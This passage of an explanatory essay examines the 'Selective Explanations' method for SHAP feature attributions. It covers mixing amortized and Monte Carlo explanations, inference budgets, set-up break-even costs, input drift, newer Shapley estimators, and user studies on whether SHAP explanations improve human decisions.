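They also looked at the 5% of test explanations with the highest errors. Recomputing explanations for 20% of the inputs reduced this group's average error by about 30% on Yelp and by more on the two tabular datasets. (They call this "20% coverage", which by their definition would mean recomputing 80%, but the figure shows the results for 20% recomputed.)

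Some of the remaining error comes from inputs that the uncertainty score missed, and some comes from inputs that the method recomputed with little benefit. With the best weight, recomputing reduces an input's squared error from $A$ to $\lambda A$, so the benefit depends on the sampling noise $V$ as well as on $A$. An input with $A=0.2$ and $V=0.05$ improves by 0.16, to 0.04. One with $A=0.3$ and $V=0.6$ improves by only 0.10, to 0.20. The method would recompute the second input first because its error is larger, even though the first would benefit more. An uncertainty score trained to predict the improvement instead of the error might make better use of the same number of inferences.

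### Better samplers have diminishing returns

In their appendix, Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated the experiment with several samplers. They used KS-32 to KS-256 and SVS-3 to SVS-12 on the tabular datasets, and KS-128 to KS-1024 and SVS-12 to SVS-50 on text. More accurate samplers gave more accurate selective explanations, but the gains became smaller, most visibly with SVS on the tabular data.

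The formula for the mix predicts this. Sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of inferences. If 1,000 inferences make the Monte Carlo explanation as accurate as the amortized one, the mix has half the amortized explanation's error. With 2,000 inferences it has a third, and with 4,000 a fifth.

Improvement is also limited by the inputs that keep their amortized explanations. At 50% coverage on Yelp, this half of the reviews has an average MSE of just under 0.07. Even if the method repaired the other half perfectly, the average over all reviews would be almost 0.035, about a third of the original 0.11.

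### Effect on the order of the features

Measured by rank correlation with the target, the Monte Carlo explanations did about as well as the amortized ones or better on all four datasets, including UCI-News and Toxigen, where their MSE was higher. The mix had a rank correlation close to that of plain replacement, or higher. Mixing therefore matters most to someone who uses the sizes of the scores, since plain replacement would often have ranked the features about as well.

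Recomputation itself did improve the rankings. On Yelp, recomputing the explanations for 20% of the reviews with SVS-12 raised the average rank correlation across all reviews from 0.2 to more than 0.3. Since only a fifth of the explanations changed, their correlations must have risen by about 0.5 on average. That is a large improvement, especially since two runs of a very similar target have a correlation of only 0.63.

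The starting point of 0.2 is low. Yang and colleagues' BERT-based explainer reached 0.61 on the same classifier, though against a different target. A better amortized explainer might therefore improve the Yelp rankings more than recomputing a fifth of them does.

In the 5% of Yelp reviews with the worst rankings, the amortized scores correlated negatively with the target, so words that should have ranked high tended to rank low. Recomputing the scores for half of all reviews made the correlation in the worst 5% positive. Some of those rankings may still be poor, since a positive correlation can be close to zero.

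### Accuracy for a given number of inferences

An operator could also use the extra inferences for plain sampling. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this by moving inputs step by step from amortized explanations to SVS with more and more orderings (3, 6 and 12 for the tabular data, and 12, 25 and 50 for text). Selective explanations had a lower error for the same average number of inferences on all four datasets.

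The largest saving in inferences they describe is on Toxigen, where they report in the May 2024 version that selective explanations with about 1,000 inferences per statement were more accurate than SVS-50 with about 6,000. If these used SVS-12, an average of 1,000 means that roughly 70% of the statements were recomputed, so the saving came from mixing as well as from selection. Plain SVS is also a weak competitor on this dataset, where one pass of the amortized explainer has a lower MSE than SVS-12. The comparison counts only the inferences for new explanations and leaves out the computation needed to set up the method.

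They also describe the trade-off between inferences and error as "near-oracle". Their oracle uses the true errors to decide how many SVS orderings each input should get, but it can't mix the results with amortized explanations. So selective explanations came close to the best possible allocation of plain SVS, but a perfect selector that could also mix the two might do considerably better.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

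All the results so far measure the distance to a target, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested the explanations on the text classifiers themselves. They removed the tokens with the highest attribution scores, up to half of each text, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. If the classifier relies on those tokens, its accuracy should fall quickly.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon tried recomputing 30%, 60% and 100% of inputs with SVS-12. On both Yelp and Toxigen, accuracy fell faster with selective explanations than with amortized ones, and faster still as they recomputed more inputs. In the May 2024 version, they note that with 60% of Yelp reviews recomputed, the accuracy curve was close to that of the target explanations for the top 30% of tokens.

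This is useful evidence because it doesn't assume the target is right. It also shows that the improvement extends to the ranking of the words, since the test removes the highest-scoring ones first. But removing a third of a review leaves broken text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the damage to the text may cause some of the fall in accuracy.

### Could newer estimators replace the sampler?

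The method works with any Monte Carlo explainer, and researchers have developed more accurate ones since 2024. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a model such as a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs. They calculate that model's Shapley values exactly, then use sampling to correct for the difference between it and the original model. They report errors up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, which samples orderings as SVS does.

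With a sampler this accurate, mixing would matter less. If the amortized explanation and the old sampler were equally accurate, the best $\lambda$ would be 0.5. An 11-fold reduction in sampling error would lower it to about 0.08, and the method would then consist mostly of deciding which inputs to recompute.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent estimator that chooses its samples adaptively. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untested combinations of features and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. At each step, the algorithm picks the combination that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values, then runs the original model on that combination and on its complement, in which the visible and hidden features swap places.

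Pairing is efficient because Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary outputs. In the earlier two-feature example, the outputs with both features and with neither differ by 0.4, and the outputs with only the first feature and with only the second differ by 0.1. The two Shapley values are half the sum of these differences, 0.25, and half the difference between them, 0.15.

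Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators, including Kernel SHAP and Witter's method, using between 256 and 8,192 inferences. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget. It needed up to about half as many inferences as its strongest competitor, OddSHAP, to reach the same accuracy.

With 111 features, choosing the samples added less than a minute for 1,024 inferences and about 15 minutes for 8,192. When each inference took at least 0.1 seconds, ShapleyOG was more accurate than the other estimators in the same total time. At 0.01 seconds per inference, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner.

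The Yelp classifier is faster than either. At the speed Monteiro Paes and colleagues report, an inference takes about 0.002 seconds, so SVS-12 explains a hundred-token review in less than three seconds. ShapleyOG would probably slow the method here, but it could be worthwhile for a much larger model. Even then, the operator should use an unbiased sampler such as SVS for the reference runs. The sampler in the mix can be biased because the method fits $\lambda$ to that sampler's actual output, but a bias in the reference runs would carry over to the weights.

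The main comparison covered 15 prediction tasks with 13 to 111 features. ShapleyOG did best on the larger tasks, which were all tabular. The only language task, based on IMDB film reviews, had 14 features, and ShapleyOG's average rank on it among the seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 inferences and 1.7 with 8,192. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a task with 1,024 features, but mainly to test a faster calculation method. A Yelp review with a hundred tokens is within the range of the tabular tests but about seven times as long as the only text inputs they tried.

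## What would a deployed system gain, and what could still mislead its users?

The main gain is control over computation. Every input needs one inference for its amortized explanation, and the recomputed fraction $1-\alpha$ needs another $n$ inferences for the Monte Carlo explanation. The average is therefore $1+(1-\alpha)n$ inferences per explanation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon turn this into a rule for the lowest coverage that keeps the average within a given budget:

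$$\alpha=\frac{n+1-\text{budget}}{n}.$$

SVS-12 takes 1,201 inferences to explain a 100-token review. At 80% coverage, the system would average about 241 inferences per explanation, a fifth of what running SVS-12 on every review would take. To keep the average to 100 inferences, the operator would have to raise coverage to 92%.

The rule assumes that every recomputation takes the same number of inferences, but SVS takes more for longer texts. If the uncertainty score mostly selected long reviews, averaging 200 tokens, the average number of inferences at 80% coverage would be 481 instead of 241. An operator could allow for this by measuring the average on the calibration data, or avoid it by using Kernel SHAP with a fixed number of inferences.

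The rule also leaves out the computation for the uncertainty score, which matters mainly for deep uncertainty because it runs 20 explainers. On the tabular datasets, where the explainers and the models they explain are all multilayer perceptrons, KS-32 at 80% coverage averages 7.4 inferences. If each explainer takes about as much computation as the model, deep uncertainty raises this average to the equivalent of 26.4 inferences, close to the 32 needed to run KS-32 on every input. That would remove most of the saving on UCI-News, the only dataset where deep uncertainty was the better score.

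Some users will also wait much longer than the average. With the Yelp classifier, four out of five users get their explanation almost at once, and the rest wait two or three seconds. If each inference took 0.1 seconds, they would wait two minutes unless the operator ran many inferences in parallel.

### When the set-up pays for itself

Before the system can explain anything, the operator has to run SVS-12 once on each of the 2,000 training inputs to get labels. Each of the 1,000 calibration inputs needs two runs, one for the mix and one as the reference. For texts of 100 tokens, these 4,000 runs take about 4.8 million inferences, or three hours on one A100 at the Yelp classifier's speed.

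At 80% coverage, each explanation after set-up saves an average of about 960 inferences compared with using SVS-12 every time. The set-up takes 4,000 SVS-12 runs and each explanation avoids 0.8 of a run, so the savings offset the set-up after about 5,000 explanations, almost regardless of text length. At 50% coverage, this would take about 8,000 explanations.

A more careful set-up takes longer to save as much computation as it uses. The table's estimates are for 100-token texts at 80% coverage and exclude the computation for training the networks.

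| Set-up | Inferences | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 training labels and 1,000 calibration inputs | 4.8 million | 5,000 |
| The same, plus 1,000 target explanations | 13.0 million | 13,500 |
| 5,000 training labels from SVS-25 and 1,000 calibration inputs | 14.9 million | 15,500 |

The second set-up lets the operator measure how far the explanations are from the target. The third uses about as much training data as Yang and colleagues needed for their BERT-based explainer, which ranked words better than the linear explainer.

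Saving inferences can also reduce accuracy. On Yelp, SVS-12 was more accurate than the amortized explainer, so an operator who keeps 80% of the amortized explanations will probably get a higher average error than with SVS-12 alone. On Toxigen, the amortized explainer was more accurate, so the operator would both save inferences and reduce the error.

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, report a much later break-even point for a different kind of model. They trained amortized explainers for neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations such as those for airflow. The explainers had to produce between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations before they saved as much computation as their training had used, depending on the equation and on the sampling method they replaced. They remark that few people outside industry will need that many explanations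 of the same model.

Selective explanations reach a net saving in computation sooner, probably because the amortized explainers are trained on only 2,000 labelled examples. A moderation service could reach 5,000 explanations in a day. An auditor who examines a few hundred decisions would do better to run SVS or Kernel SHAP directly.

### New models and new inputs

When the deployed model is retrained, the operator has to compute new labels, because the old ones describe how the previous model responded to hidden features. The operator then has to refit the amortized explainer, the uncertainty score, the threshold and the combination weights. If the operator retrains every week and users request 3,000 explanations a week, the basic set-up uses more computation than it saves before the next retraining.

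Retraining a model, even on the same data, can change the decisions that need explaining. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024), which Monteiro Paes and Calmon co-wrote, found that about 30% of texts received a moderation decision that could change with the random seed used in training. Deep uncertainty measures a similar dependence on the seed in the explanations.

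The inputs can also change while the model stays the same. The operator sets the threshold on calibration data, so it gives the intended coverage only while new inputs resemble those data. Suppose users start writing about unfamiliar subjects, and 40% of inputs exceed the threshold instead of 20%. The average number of inferences per input would rise from 241 to 481, which the operator would at least notice. Resetting the threshold would bring the average back down and requires only the uncertainty scores of recent inputs.

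A change that leaves the uncertainty scores low is harder to notice. For example, a new slang insult might be decisive for a toxicity classifier but missing from the explainer's training data. The uncertainty network was trained on the same data, which included no errors on that word, so it might accept the explanation. The explanations would get worse while the amount of computation stayed the same.

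As a safeguard, the operator could run SVS-12 on a random 1% of the accepted inputs and track how far the results are from the amortized explanations. This would add about ten inferences per input on average. Sampling noise alone produces some distance, so the operator would look for an increase over the distance measured on the calibration data.

### Whether accurate SHAP scores help people decide

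"Selective Explanations" treats an explanation as good if it is close to SHAP. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon justify this measure by citing six works that they say validated the usefulness of explanations such as SHAP through user studies and automated metrics. One of those works found no benefit for the task it tested.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people recognise a classifier's false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students judged census records that a model had classified as belonging to people earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each record first without SHAP scores and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them, and an equivalence test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points.

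In a second experiment, 57 participants judged predictions about school pupils' grades. SHAP again produced no significant improvement, but it did change how they reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had no scores.

In the census experiment, Weerts and colleagues used an exact algorithm for tree-based models, so approximation error can't explain the lack of benefit. A selective explainer that reproduced those scores perfectly wouldn't have helped the students any more. SHAP may still be useful for other purposes. They cite an earlier experiment in which Shapley-based explanations made people significantly better at predicting a model's output, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

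### A study with fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested amortized explanations directly in a more recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They compared eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in the values they substitute for hidden features, and trained amortized explainers for all eight so that speed and software would not affect the comparison.

Thirty-seven participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, including maternal health, credit and real card payments. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and the person's or transaction's data. Most cases also came with an explanation, which showed the four features with the largest attribution scores in a bar chart and in short written reasons. Participants decided whether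 the case was a risk and rated their confidence. Every participant also reviewed cases without an explanation, and the researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty and experience.

The second column of the table shows how often the amortized explainer found the same top feature as a long Kernel SHAP run. The last two columns are odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no effect.

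| Values substituted for hidden features | Top feature found | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| The average | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Values taken together from a random case | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Values drawn separately from random cases | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
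| Values that would change the prediction | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.30 |

None of the variants reliably improved participants' decisions, but three raised their confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58. For someone who would otherwise report strong confidence in half of all cases, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%.

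Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Their results support this only indirectly, because people's confidence rose but their accuracy didn't reliably change. The results therefore don't show that explanations led people to accept more wrong predictions. They also don't rule out a moderate benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the variant with the highest accuracy ratio, 1.19, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7.

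The two variants with the least accurate amortized explainers had the largest effects on confidence. In one of them, the explainer identified the wrong top feature almost half the time. Eight variants are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in more than accuracy. But participants in these two variants clearly became more confident even though the explanations were often poor approximations.

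The study did not test selective explanations, because no participant saw a recomputed explanation. It also didn't compare accurate and inaccurate versions of the same variant. The results therefore don't show that repairing explanations is useless. Participants might have made better decisions if the explainers had found the right top feature every time, although there was no sign of this with the two variants that found it 90% of the time.

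The study implies that a lower MSE for selective explanations isn't evidence of better decisions. It also weakens the case for relying on tests that remove the highest-scoring features, like the one on Yelp and Toxigen. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a similar test and found that better results were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Such a test can still show that an explanation reflects the model's behaviour.

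An operator could show users the uncertainty score and warn them when an explanation may be inaccurate. This might reduce unwarranted confidence, but users could also mistake the score for a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. The score applies only to the explanation, and a prediction can be wrong even when its explanation is accurate.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues limit their conclusions to fast models for tabular data, used in a controlled setting. They caution that results may differ for text and images, and they note that they couldn't observe how analysts adapt over time. Their findings therefore apply more directly to UCI-Adult, a tabular dataset, than to Yelp or Toxigen, which contain text.

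### Other attribution methods, images and generated text

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon note that they tested only Shapley values and didn't test image classifiers or generative language models. Selective explanations should also work for any other attribution method that has both an amortized and a Monte Carlo explainer.

The gap for images looks easier to close, since Covert and colleagues had already trained amortized explainers on photographs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon say that no amortized explainers were available for generative models. An explainer for a review classifier can learn separate weights for each of the two possible outputs, but a generative model can produce any text, so its explainer would have to take the output into account as well as the input.

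*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, a separate paper by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), presents MExGen, a framework for explaining generative models without amortization. Like SHAP, MExGen hides parts of the input, but it also has to turn the change in the generated text into a number, for instance by measuring how similar the new output is to the original. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

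This keeps the number of inferences manageable. For a document of 30 sentences and 600 tokens, the first pass takes about 300 inferences at ten per sentence, while running SVS-12 on every token would take 7,201. In tests on summarization and question answering, removing the parts that MExGen ranked highest generally changed the output more than removing the parts that an existing SHAP-based method ranked highest.

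They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations seemed more faithful to the model. The participants preferred explanations based on text similarity to ones based on the model's output probabilities, although automated tests had shown no such advantage. The researchers note that this measures perceived fidelity, not actual fidelity. They also warn that someone could steer an explanation algorithm to hide undesirable behaviour in a model. A selective explainer would not protect against this, because it would reproduce the manipulated target explanations.

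In November 2025, Wei, Luss and colleagues released a software toolkit that includes MExGen. Their paper, *ICX360*, still listed amortization as a desirable way to make such methods more efficient.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon answered "NA" to the question about positive and negative effects on society in the checklist that NeurIPS requires with each paper. They wrote that the social impact "is not clear beyond the impacts of the attribution methods themselves". This is reasonable for a method that approximates existing explanations, but the method would also let operators show explanations to many more people. If SHAP makes people more confident without improving their decisions, a system that explains every prediction would have that effect on more people.
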